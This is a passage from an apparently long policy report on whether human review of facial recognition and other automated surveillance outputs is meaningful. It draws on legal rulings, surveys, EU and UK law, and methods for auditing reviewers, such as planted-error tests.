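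In October 2025 the technology news site 404 Media published a statement by Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. He said ICE officials had told the committee that a match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an agent could ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen.

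Thompson opposes the app, and his statement is a second-hand account of what officials said, not a published instruction. The Department of Homeland Security defends Mobile Fortify as a lawful tool with a high match threshold. But if Thompson's account is accurate, the agency has made a formality of a step that could have corroborated the match. An agent who obeyed would be following policy, not showing automation bias, so training in how to compare faces would not help.

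Even with a high threshold, if one scan in 10,000 returned the wrong person, agents who made 100,000 scans would get about ten wrong identities. Most of those people could probably clear up the mistake with documents, if the agent was willing to consider them. In January 2026, 404 Media reported testimony that the app had returned two different names for one detained woman, both wrong. An agent can tell from conflicting names that something is wrong, but has no such sign when the app returns only one wrong name.

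### Lavender and twenty seconds per target

Reviewers may be free to reject an output but have almost no time to find a reason to. In ‘Lavender’ (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to recommend people in Gaza as targets. His account relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war. They said Lavender at one stage marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

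Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One described himself as a stamp of approval. According to the report, the military had checked a sample of the system's recommendations and found about 10% were wrong.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would be wrongly marked as militants. Checking each person's sex would remove women marked by mistake, but not a man with a militant's name or a phone that a militant had once used. To find those errors, an officer would need to examine the underlying intelligence, which takes far longer than 20 seconds.

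The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the requirements of international law. The Guardian also published the officers' accounts, but it had received them from the same journalists, so its report is not independent confirmation.

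Six officers can describe how they and their colleagues worked, but not how every unit reviewed targets throughout the war. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target, what they opened and how often they rejected a recommendation would help settle the dispute, which the written requirement for an independent examination leaves unresolved.

### Foreign students' visas

In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The department was looking for apparent supporters of Hamas and other designated terrorist groups so that it could revoke their visas. A model can easily misread sarcasm or a quotation, so human review is clearly useful here.

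People reviewed cases in the wider campaign against student protesters. At a trial in Massachusetts in July 2025, a homeland security official testified that analysts had written reports on campaigners, many of whose names came from Canary Mission, a website that lists critics of Israel. The reports went to the State Department, where officials decided what action to take.

The university teachers' and Middle East scholars' associations that brought the case objected that the government was punishing non-citizens for political speech, not that the analysts had identified the wrong people. Judge William Young agreed in September 2025, ruling that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by targeting pro-Palestinian campaigners for deportation in order to intimidate others. The government had denied having such a policy.

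The ruling concerned the deportation policy, not the software, and would apply equally if analysts had found every name by hand. An analyst who correctly confirmed that a student had written an article criticising Israel would have prevented a misidentification, but would also have given officials what they needed to punish the student for writing it.

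## Surveys of system users and of the public

Lawsuits show how a few reviewers came to approve a wrong match, but not how many reviewers know the rules. In 2026 the Home Office asked police staff who use the national database about their knowledge of the rules. It had already surveyed the public about facial recognition, so we can compare what reviewers remember of their training with what the public hears about it.

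### What police database users know

The Home Office published *Police user insights on retrospective facial recognition* at the same time as the inspectorate's report. The paper draws on answers from 779 users of the Police National Database, 13% of those eligible. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, according to Biometric Update. Biometric Update also reports, apparently from the same survey, that roughly a third of officers either wrongly thought a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification or were unsure.

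With 779 answers from about 6,000 eligible users, these figures have a margin of error of only about three percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is who chose to answer. People who run facial searches every week may have been more willing to reply, and they probably know more than occasional users. But people annoyed about a lack of training also had a good reason to reply.

If 65% of the respondents recalled no recent training, but only 40% of the other users would have said the same, the figure for all users would be about 43%. That is much lower than 65% but still a lot of people. Similarly, if a third of the respondents did not know the rule on evidence, that is about 260 people, even if everyone who did not respond knew it.

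Most respondents said they had received no training in the past year, but they may have been trained earlier. The government's *Summary* of the tests on the search software states that all database users receive training from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Someone who took a course in 2022 could truthfully report no training in the past year. But that course could not have covered the software's bias, which ministers learned about in October 2024. Some respondents may also have forgotten a short online module. Attendance records would show how many, though training that a reviewer has forgotten is unlikely to help them much.

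The figure on legal evidence combines officers who were unsure with officers who were confidently wrong, and the two groups may behave differently. An unsure officer might look up the rule or ask a colleague, while a confidently wrong one has no reason to. That officer might tell an investigator that the software has "identified" the suspect, and the investigator might then see no need to look for other evidence.

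Inspectors found the weakest understanding among less experienced investigators, who receive matches from the database users. If a third of investigators also misunderstood the rule, and matches reached them at random, neither the user nor the investigator would understand it in about one case in nine. The real share could be higher, because colleagues in a poorly trained force are likely to have the same gaps in understanding.

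### Four uses described to the public

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports on a survey of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. Researchers invited a random sample from an existing panel in January 2025, and 40% of those invited took part. Of the respondents, 64% supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. After weighting, the sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,700 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

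The ministry that promotes the technology helped write the questionnaire and consulted police bodies about it. However, POST notes that other independent surveys have produced similar results.

Respondents read short descriptions of four uses and rated how acceptable each was. Only one description said explicitly that an officer reviews the match.

| Use | What the description said about officers | Always or usually acceptable | At least sometimes acceptable |
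|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective search for a suspect | The technology alerts an officer to a potential match | 81% | 97% |
| Live search for a vulnerable person | Officers approach the person and check their wellbeing | 65% | 91% |
| Live search for a suspect | An officer reviews the match and approaches the person | 59% | 88% |
| Identity check with a phone | An officer takes the photo and runs the comparison | 50% | 84% |

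The use with an explicit human review came third of the four. The uses differ in many other ways, so this does not show that human review reduced support. Searching for a missing person is easier to support than searching for a suspect, and searching CCTV footage after a crime does not involve scanning a whole street.

The result for retrospective searches is more informative. Four in five people found such searches always or usually acceptable after reading a description that did not mention comparison by a trained operator or corroboration. They may have assumed that the police would check a match before acting on it, or they may not have thought about it. No question in the published results separates these explanations, so the results do not show how much of the public's support depends on human review.

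Many respondents also knew little about the technology. Only 25% had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of facial recognition, and 34% had never heard of the phone version. The questionnaire's two or three sentences may have been the first explanation those people had of how it works.

### Comfort, trust and knowledge

A smaller survey from January 2026 suggests that people can accept a police tool without fully trusting the police to use it. Policing Insight reports that almost 80% of the 1,001 respondents were comfortable with searches against a watchlist, but only about 55% trusted the police to use the technology. Support for using it in criminal investigations was 89%, almost unchanged from 90% in 2020.

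The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* reports a survey, not yet peer reviewed at the time, in which only around 10% of people felt confident they knew a lot about how and when police use the technology. The researchers, who also wrote the article, argue that public understanding has fallen behind improvements in accuracy. They also say that the systems now used in the UK are no less accurate for non-white faces. That claim was too generous to the national database search, whose bias the government had disclosed two months earlier.

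In research commissioned by the ICO, 49% of respondents believed that facial recognition may work less effectively for certain demographic groups, which was true of the national search tool. When the Home Office gave people a list of possible concerns, only 20% chose the risk that the technology could be biased. The questions differ, because a person can think the technology may be biased without counting that among their own concerns. Neither percentage alone is a good measure of how much the public knows about bias.

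In the Home Office's results, support for police use of facial recognition differed greatly with trust in the police. It was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. Only 39% of the second group were opposed, so about three in ten had no firm view.

This matters for human review because the reviewer usually works for the police. A promise that an officer will check each match may reassure people who already trust officers, but people who distrust officers have less reason to be reassured. An independent reviewer might reassure them more, though the survey did not test this.

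The survey is also less precise about the groups most affected by the known bias. It included 207 Black respondents, which gives a margin of error of at least seven percentage points for that group. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says officials supplemented the survey with a public dialogue among under-represented groups. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* describes the dialogue's 47-page report as the results of the public consultation, but the Home Office treats the two as separate exercises. A dialogue can explore why a group objects and what checks would convince its members, whereas a consultation mostly attracts people who already have something to say.

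### Concerns that a reviewer cannot settle

The most common concern in the Home Office survey, chosen by 68% of respondents, was that someone could misuse or hack the technology. False identification of suspects (49%) and a lack of control over what data police can collect (46%) came next. An officer who compares two faces carefully can reduce the risk of false identification, but can do almost nothing about hacking or the amount of data the police hold, and may be the person who misuses the system.

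Only 19% were concerned that the technology is unreliable or inaccurate, far fewer than worried about false identification. People may think that mistakes are rare but serious, or some may have been thinking of mistakes by officers rather than by the software. But only 32% chose greater accuracy or reliability than police officers as a benefit, so there is no sign of a widespread belief that the technology is better than a person.

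Research for the ICO comes closer to the question of how officers use a match. It found that worry about privacy, civil liberties and officers relying too heavily on the software best predicted people's discomfort. This is a correlation, and general distrust of the police could cause both the worry and the discomfort. But it suggests that the public doubts the reviewer as well as the algorithm, and people with those doubts would want to know what officers do when they disagree with the software.

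People's answers also depended on where and why the police use the technology. In the Home Office survey, 81% accepted live facial recognition at airports but only 37% on residential streets. In high-crime areas, 45% thought it was always acceptable, compared with 14% in low-crime areas. Better review of the alerts would not change where the police use the cameras.

Seventeen per cent of respondents said they would consider avoiding an area with live facial recognition or spending less time there, 4% said they would avoid it completely, and 8% said they would be more willing to go. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would stay away or consider doing so. People may not act as they say they would in a survey, but someone who avoids a town centre never passes the camera, so an officer has no mistake about them to correct. If the concern is that surveillance discourages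 people from going to a protest or a place of worship, such avoidance is part of the harm, even if the system produces no false alerts.

People may also leave out conditions when they give a general answer. Of the 306 people who said that live facial recognition was never acceptable for finding suspects, 54% accepted it for murder when asked about specific offences, and only 30% still rejected it for every offence. Supporters may have similar exceptions in mind. The Information Commissioner's Office concludes from its own research that people support police use provided the technology is accurate and unbiased, respects privacy and clearly benefits society. A police force that quotes the level of support therefore needs evidence that its use of the technology meets those conditions.

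### Testing whether a human reviewer raises trust

Researchers could test whether people value human review by giving everyone the same description of a facial search but telling only half of them that an officer checks each match. If the two groups are otherwise alike, any difference in acceptance beyond chance would be due to that added information. With a sample the size of the Home Office's, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about five points.

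A third group could read that the officer has had no recent training and has 20 seconds for each match. If acceptance were equally high in both groups that read about a reviewer, the mention of a person would be raising it, regardless of the quality of the review. Lower acceptance in the third group would mean that people were responding to the quality of the review, which would give police forces a reason to publish how much training and time their reviewers get.

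There are reasons to expect either result. In Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues' experiments with digital police services, explanations of any kind increased trust, so a reassuring sentence about human review might also increase it. But in Howard and colleagues' face-matching study, more volunteers said they distrusted identifications made by other people than said they distrusted those made by computers. Those volunteers were not judging the police, however, and a person may want a human to be responsible for an arrest even if they think a computer is better at comparing faces.

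In national security, human review can make a search feel more intrusive. Suppose software searches a million private messages and flags 1,000 for an analyst to read. The analyst can clear people whom the software has misunderstood, but only by reading their messages. Some people may object only when a human reads what they wrote, while others may object more to the software, because no agency could pay enough analysts to read all million messages.

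A survey that compared "a machine search" with "a human search" would mix these objections together, because people would probably imagine the machine searching far more messages. Researchers could vary the searcher and the number of messages separately. Some respondents could read about software searching 1,000 messages and others about analysts searching the same number, and researchers could then repeat the comparison with a million messages. Without this separation, a preference for one searcher would be weak evidence that people care about who does the searching rather than how many people it affects.

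### The trained reviewer whom the public hears about

The Home Office's guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, tells the public that police send images to "someone who has been trained to use facial recognition". The *Summary* goes further and says that both a trained user and an investigating officer visually assess every possible match. Most readers would probably assume that the trained person was trained fairly recently and knows what a match can prove.

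The survey of database users suggests that this picture is often wrong. Most of the users who responded remembered no training from the past year, and a substantial minority of officers did not know a basic legal limit on the results. The official statements can still be literally true if every user once took a course, but they give the public less reason for confidence than they seem to.

The inspectorate has asked the College of Policing to review the training and wants mandatory training in place by December 2027. Kathryn Stone, the inspector who presented the findings for HMICFRS, said police must be able to show that "decisions are still subject to human judgment". Repeating the user survey could show whether more people remember their training and know the rule on evidence.

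The survey could not show whether operators catch more errors. An operator can know that a match is not legal evidence and still pick the wrong face. Knowing the rule should mainly help with the next step, because an investigator who understands that a match proves little has a reason to check an alibi.

The Home Office could learn more by testing the same users on candidate lists with known answers, including some without the right person. It could then check whether their scores varied with how recently they were trained and whether they knew the rule. If recently trained users knew the rule but accepted as many wrong faces as the others, the College of Policing would know that its course teaches procedure but not face matching.

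## Legal and practical tests of whether a review is real

Training records alone cannot show that a police force's reviews of facial recognition matches work, because an operator who knows every rule can still approve a wrong match. Legislators and judges in the EU and the UK have described some of what a reviewer needs, but they rarely explain how to measure it. Some of the most detailed duties do not apply yet.

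### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many police and border uses of AI as high-risk. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, lists what the person overseeing the system must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
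- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

Understanding and interpreting the output are forms of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, while overriding and stopping the system are forms of causal power. The list does not include time. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An analyst who needs a manager's permission for every override arguably lacks that authority.

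Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item. In Carragher and Hancock's face-matching experiments, some participants knew exactly how accurate the system was and still followed some of its mistakes. A developer could put a warning on the screen and claim to have met the requirement, even if the warning didn't lead reviewers to reject any more false matches.

Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of these systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the assessment must describe the human oversight measures but does not have to include evidence that they work.

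### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live and retrospective facial recognition. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to an explanatory recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, both people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

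How much the second person adds depends on what "separately" means in practice. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 40% of false matches. If their errors were independent, they would both accept only 16%. But some faces are harder to judge than others, so reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If half the false matches are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer accepts 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, they will both accept 25% of the total. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and agrees nine times out of ten, the figure rises to 36%, close to the 40% for a single reviewer.

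The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, compares the two arrangements in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS says that a second person who checks the first one's decision has time for reflection, while two people working independently are less likely to share a bias. For face matching, the arithmetic favours independent review, though it will also miss some true matches that only one reviewer recognises.

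The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are the most likely to arrest or deport somebody after a wrong match. A legislature could use this exception narrowly, for example by dropping the second check for live alerts, when the person is walking away, but keeping it for searches at a desk, or it could exempt the police from the second check in both cases.

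Even then, police could not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of a retrospective search. They would also have to document each use in the police file and report on their use every year. These records would help an auditor, but the word "solely" does not specify how much a person must contribute.

### Systems outside the Act and duties that start later

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who uses them. Software that an intelligence service used only to search messages for threats to national security would therefore be exempt. If police used the same software to investigate ordinary drug dealing, its use would no longer be exclusively for national security. Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, notes that national security is difficult to separate from public security, so many real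 cases will be less clear than this one.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for policing and borders, citing delays in technical standards and national supervision. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

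The duties will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could therefore introduce a facial search tool in November 2027 and have nearly three years before its operators must have the abilities Article 14 requires. As of December 2026, somebody arrested after a careless review cannot rely on that article.

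### When a score is already the decision

Data protection law already gives people in the EU extra protection against important decisions made solely by automated means, so organisations have an incentive to say that a person was involved. *Humanwashing* predicts that the vast majority of AI systems will fall outside this protection for that reason.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule on automated decisions by adding a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender, which then refused a loan. Although the lender made the final decision, the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

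The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but only SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score. Police officers who approve a face match are in much the same position as the lender.

The SCHUFA ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not govern police investigations. A separate directive for the police restricts decisions based solely on automated processing in similar words, so a court might apply the same reasoning, but the ruling does not settle the question. It does suggest a useful test, which is whether the officer would have acted differently on the same other evidence if the software had reported no match. The software has in effect made the decision if officers arrest nearly everyone it identifies, whatever else is in the file, but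 it has only provided a lead if they arrest people only after finding further evidence, such as stolen goods or phone records.

The EDPS recommends something similar in practice, though it says its paper is not a legal interpretation. If operators rely heavily on recommendations, an organisation should presume that the process is automated and organise its oversight accordingly. For example, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool in 2017 to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool.

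### Individual review of air passengers

The Court of Justice described the reviewer's work in more detail in its 2022 ruling on airline passenger data. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, had challenged Belgium's version of the EU screening rules. The Court upheld the EU directive but interpreted it narrowly.

It held that the staff who examine flagged passengers need clear rules and objective criteria. They must check whether a match concerns somebody who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing is free of discrimination. They must also document the review so that others can check its lawfulness. If the human review conflicts with the automated result, authorities must give preference to the human review where necessary.

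Staff who see only one booking at a time can confirm a passenger's identity but can rarely tell whether the system discriminates, so a unit would also have to show them results for many passengers.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review, because the directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The judges added that it might be impossible to find out why such a program had flagged somebody, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court. A model that stopped learning before it was used would be a harder case, because its criteria would be fixed but the passenger might still be unable to learn what they were.

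The ruling dealt with overreach separately. A country may screen flights within the EU only on selected routes or at selected airports, unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat. It also may not keep every passenger's data for five years.

### Why a human check did not settle the bias question in Bridges

In the UK, the leading case is *Bridges*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged South Wales Police over its trials of live facial recognition. The court found the use unlawful, partly because the policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Having an officer check the face matches, even with perfect accuracy, would not have corrected either problem.

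The court also found that the force had breached its equality duty, which requires public authorities to consider how their policies may affect different groups. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details of its training data, but the judges held that this did not release the force from its duty.

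The lower court had been reassured by the fact that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted. The Court of Appeal said this was not enough, because people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers. It mentioned the warning that judges give juries about eyewitnesses. The court said the force had to investigate whether the software was biased, and that having an officer review matches did not replace that investigation. It did not find that the software was biased.

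This ruling is the clearest legal answer to the assurance that officers always make the decision. Four years later, when ministers learned of the bias in the national search tool, police chiefs again cited human safeguards.

### The later challenge to the Metropolitan Police

In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a second major challenge to live facial recognition, brought by Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2026), the system matched Thompson in February 2024 with a watchlist photograph of his brother. Police stopped him near London Bridge, asked him to prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints.

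The court ruled on whether a Metropolitan Police policy gave officers too much discretion, not on whether officers had reviewed Thompson's match properly. The force adopted the policy seven months after the stop, and the judges held that it did not give officers too much discretion. The policy allows deployments only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment after assessing its proportionality.

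The claimants objected that officers could choose hotspots using "operational experience". The court took this to mean the force's collective, evidence-based experience, used alongside crime data, rather than one officer's hunch. It considered the rules materially different from those in *Bridges*.

The ruling is a substantial but narrow victory for the police on discretion. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or bring a claim under the equality duty. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reports that the court said they had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) also says the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*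 (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that the decision was set to go to appeal.

### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old rules on automated decisions, including those for the police. Under the new rules, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

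The Information Commissioner's Office has long advised that reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority and competence to go against it. Routinely approving outputs is not enough. The Home Office's statement that facial recognition is "not automated decision making" is therefore partly a claim about how officers behave. Its accuracy could depend on whether an investigator checks an alibi or simply arrests the person named on the screen.

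These laws and rulings require the reviewer to have knowledge, criteria, authority and a real influence on the result. None specifies what share of errors a reviewer should catch. The EDPS sees an urgent need for standard ways to measure how well oversight works.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Organisations often have the override rate to hand, but it doesn't show whether reviewers override the right outputs. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong. One reviewer overrides exactly those 20, and another overrides 20 chosen at random. Both have an override rate of 2%.

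The random reviewer will catch an average of only 0.4 wrong outputs (2% of 20), and about two times in three will catch none. They will also reject 19 or 20 correct outputs. The override rate does not distinguish this reviewer from a perfect one, and neither do the rates at which European officials discard passenger alerts or Spanish police officers change risk levels.

An organisation needs to know what share of wrong outputs reviewers reject and what share of correct outputs they keep. In ordinary work, nobody knows for certain which outputs are wrong, but the organisation can estimate both shares by adding some cases to which it already knows the answer.

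### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airports already test screeners with a technique called Threat Image Projection. According to the EDPS, the software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells screeners immediately whether they found or missed them. A police force could similarly include candidate lists without the right person in its operators' ordinary work.

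If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. The random reviewer, who overrides 2% of everything, would catch one on average. So 50 planted errors are easily enough to tell a real reviewer from a nominal one.

Fifty planted errors are too few for finer comparisons. If a reviewer caught 30 of 50, took a course and then caught 36 of another 50, the improvement from 60 to 72% could easily be due to chance. With 200 planted errors and the same 60% detection rate, the 95% confidence interval would narrow to about 53 to 67%. A small force could combine the results of several reviewers, but a good average might then hide a reviewer who approves everything.

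Planted errors also make mistakes more common, and reviewers who see more errors may become more alert than usual. Adding 50 to the original 1,000 outputs would raise the share of wrong ones from 2% to nearly 7%. Spreading the same 50 over 10,000 outputs would raise it only to about 2.5%, but the test would take longer.

The test is easy to game. A manager can plant obvious errors, such as a face of the wrong sex, and report excellent results. Reviewers may recognise planted cases by a file name or unusually good image quality, then relax for the rest of the day. The planted faces should be lookalikes that the software has returned. The test should also include planted correct outputs, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

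For live alerts, the organisation also has to make sure nobody acts on a test. A warning can reach armed police even after reviewers have cancelled it, as happened in Baltimore County, so testing officers with recorded alerts would be safer.

### Time and recorded reasons

Time per case can show that a review was impossible. If a file takes three minutes to read and the reviewer approved it in ten seconds, they did not read it. Average time is less useful because it can hide such cases. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of 900 cases and eight and a half minutes on each of the other 100 averages one minute per case, but most people in those files got almost no review. Auditors should look at the whole distribution of times and at what the reviewer opened.

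The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. In an example from the EDPS, a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows somebody driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. Reviewers can also inflate the recorded time by leaving a file open while they do something else. A minimum time would catch the ten-second approvals but would not make reviewers examine files more carefully.

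Recorded reasons let others check the reviewer's thinking. A colleague can confirm or dispute "the scar above the left eye is visible in both images" but can do little with "faces match." But reviewers under pressure can copy the same sentence into every file or have a chatbot write one. An auditor could look for repeated wording, or give a second examiner the stated reason and the full candidate list and see whether the examiner picks the same face.

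Detailed reasons can still be wrong, as they were when the Michigan examiner picked Robert Williams. Recording them before the reviewer sees the system's answer at least shows whether that answer changed the reviewer's mind.

### Independent evidence and freedom to disagree

An auditor can count how many approved matches had evidence from another source, such as a payment record or an alibi check, before police acted. But a police force could record every match as corroborated by counting a lineup witness or a second facial recognition system as independent.

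The record should also show whether anyone looked for evidence that the match was wrong. An investigator who searches only until something fits the suspect will find corroboration against most innocent people too.

It is harder to tell from a log whether reviewers are free to disagree, because those who expect trouble for overriding the system may never try. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that some managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could stop wrong notices, but their targets rewarded volume.

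Staff may also defer to their employer without an explicit order. The EDPS describes experiments that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from a fair AI system and some from a biased one. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the biased one, and tended to put the company's interests first.

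An auditor can check whether rejecting an output takes more effort than accepting it, for instance a form and a manager's signature instead of one click. They can also count how many overrides managers reverse and survey reviewers anonymously about what happens when they disagree. An organisation that wants to look tolerant of overrides might set a quota for them, but a busy reviewer could meet a 2% quota by rejecting 20 outputs in every 1,000 at random.

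### Signs of nominal review

None of these signs proves that a review is nominal, but each gives an auditor good reason to investigate.

| Sign | Legal or empirical basis |
|---|---|
| Rejecting an output requires permission or harms the reviewer's career | Article 14 requires the ability to override; Polish managers discouraged it |
| Reviewers do not know the system's weaknesses | Article 14 requires them to understand its limits; UK operators were unaware of the national search tool's bias |
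| Reviewers approve cases faster than anyone could read them | UK law asks for meaningful involvement; Israeli officers described checks of 20 seconds |
| The output leads to the same action almost every time, whatever the other evidence | The SCHUFA ruling on scores that others draw on strongly |
| Reviewers have no written criteria for accepting a match | The passenger-data ruling requires objective criteria |
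| A second reviewer sees the first one's answer | The AI Act requires separate verification; displayed answers changed people's judgements in experiments |
| Managers cite the reviewer when someone asks about bias | The Court of Appeal rejected this answer in *Bridges* |
| The organisation knows its override rate but has never tested reviewers on known errors | A perfect reviewer and a random one can have the same rate |

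## Proposed oversight above the individual reviewer

Even a reviewer who catches every planted error does not control the surveillance programme. The main proposals give that control to a regulator, a judge, a legislature, an expert board or the company that supplies the software.

| Who would decide | What they would see | What they could stop | Concern it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A UK regulator | Bias tests and evidence of compliance | A police force's use of a technology, through a court | Data ethics, and some overreach |
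| A judge or independent authority, before each police deployment | The police's reasons, location and watchlist | The deployment | Overreach |
| A judge or commission approving intelligence warrants | The warrant application | The surveillance, before it starts | Overreach |
| The US Congress, under a framework statute | Classified reports on high-risk systems | A type of use, by changing the law or the budget | Overreach, and some explainability |
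| An expert board with access to secrets | Records of classified programmes | Nothing directly, if it can only advise | Part of all three |
| The supplier | Contract terms, and perhaps little of the actual use | Uses that the contract or the model rules out | Overreach |

### The UK government's plan for the police

In November 2026 the government published its plan for a law on police facial recognition. Under the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), forces could use only technology that had passed independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. Its use would have to be proportionate and "intelligence led", which the ministry explains as using it only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog would check compliance and help develop a statutory code of practice.

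Biometric Update describes the watchdog as having the power to pause deployments, but the Home Office says only that, in extreme cases, it could take enforcement action that might end in a court injunction against a force. The watchdog would therefore have to persuade a judge, probably after the deployments had begun. This protects the police from a rash regulator, but a force could keep using the cameras during the court case.

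Of the plan's measures, bias testing best fits a known failure, the bias in the national search tool. But police leaders already knew of that bias when they lowered the match threshold again in 2024. A bias test applies only to the threshold tested, so the regulator would need a say over later threshold changes as well as a certificate issued before the software is introduced.

The rule on intelligence could restrict very little. Suppose one person in 5,000 is wanted on a warrant. A random crowd of 20,000 would then include four wanted people on average, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. A commander could honestly believe that wanted people might be present in almost any busy shopping street. The rule would be much stricter if it required intelligence about a named person.

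The government also declined to limit the technology to the most serious crimes. Its consultation response, quoted in Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*, treats seriousness as one factor, alongside the scale of the deployment and its effect on people's rights. The same article describes a government plan to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events. Watchlists could include people who had overstayed a visa, which the reporting describes as a civil matter.

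The Home Office named the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, as one of the external overseers of the immigration policy. Webster told Liberty Investigates that nobody had consulted him and that immigration use was outside his remit. The planned law might close this gap, because the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends it to "other public bodies" as well as the police.

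Webster supports the plan's general direction. But in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, what will go into the Act rather than the code, and whether the new body will have enough money. Big Brother Watch is much more critical, arguing that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when police breach them.

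The law will be part of the Police Reform Bill, which the government confirmed in the King's Speech in May 2026. In July a parliamentary committee questioned the Home Secretary about the delay, according to Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. On 17 November Webster was still waiting for ministers to lay the Bill before Parliament. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners' *Public confidence is central to national police reform* describes MPs taking evidence on the wider police reforms on 1 December.

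### Approval before the cameras go out

Twelve organisations, including Liberty, Justice and the Open Rights Group, want the law to settle more of these questions in advance. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* sets out their joint demands. Police could use live facial recognition only where there is a threat to life, to find someone they reasonably believe has committed a serious crime, or to search for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking. They would have to show that the person they are looking for will be at the chosen location and that other ways of finding them have failed. The groups also want to keep the cameras away from schools, places of worship, health centres, polling stations and protests.

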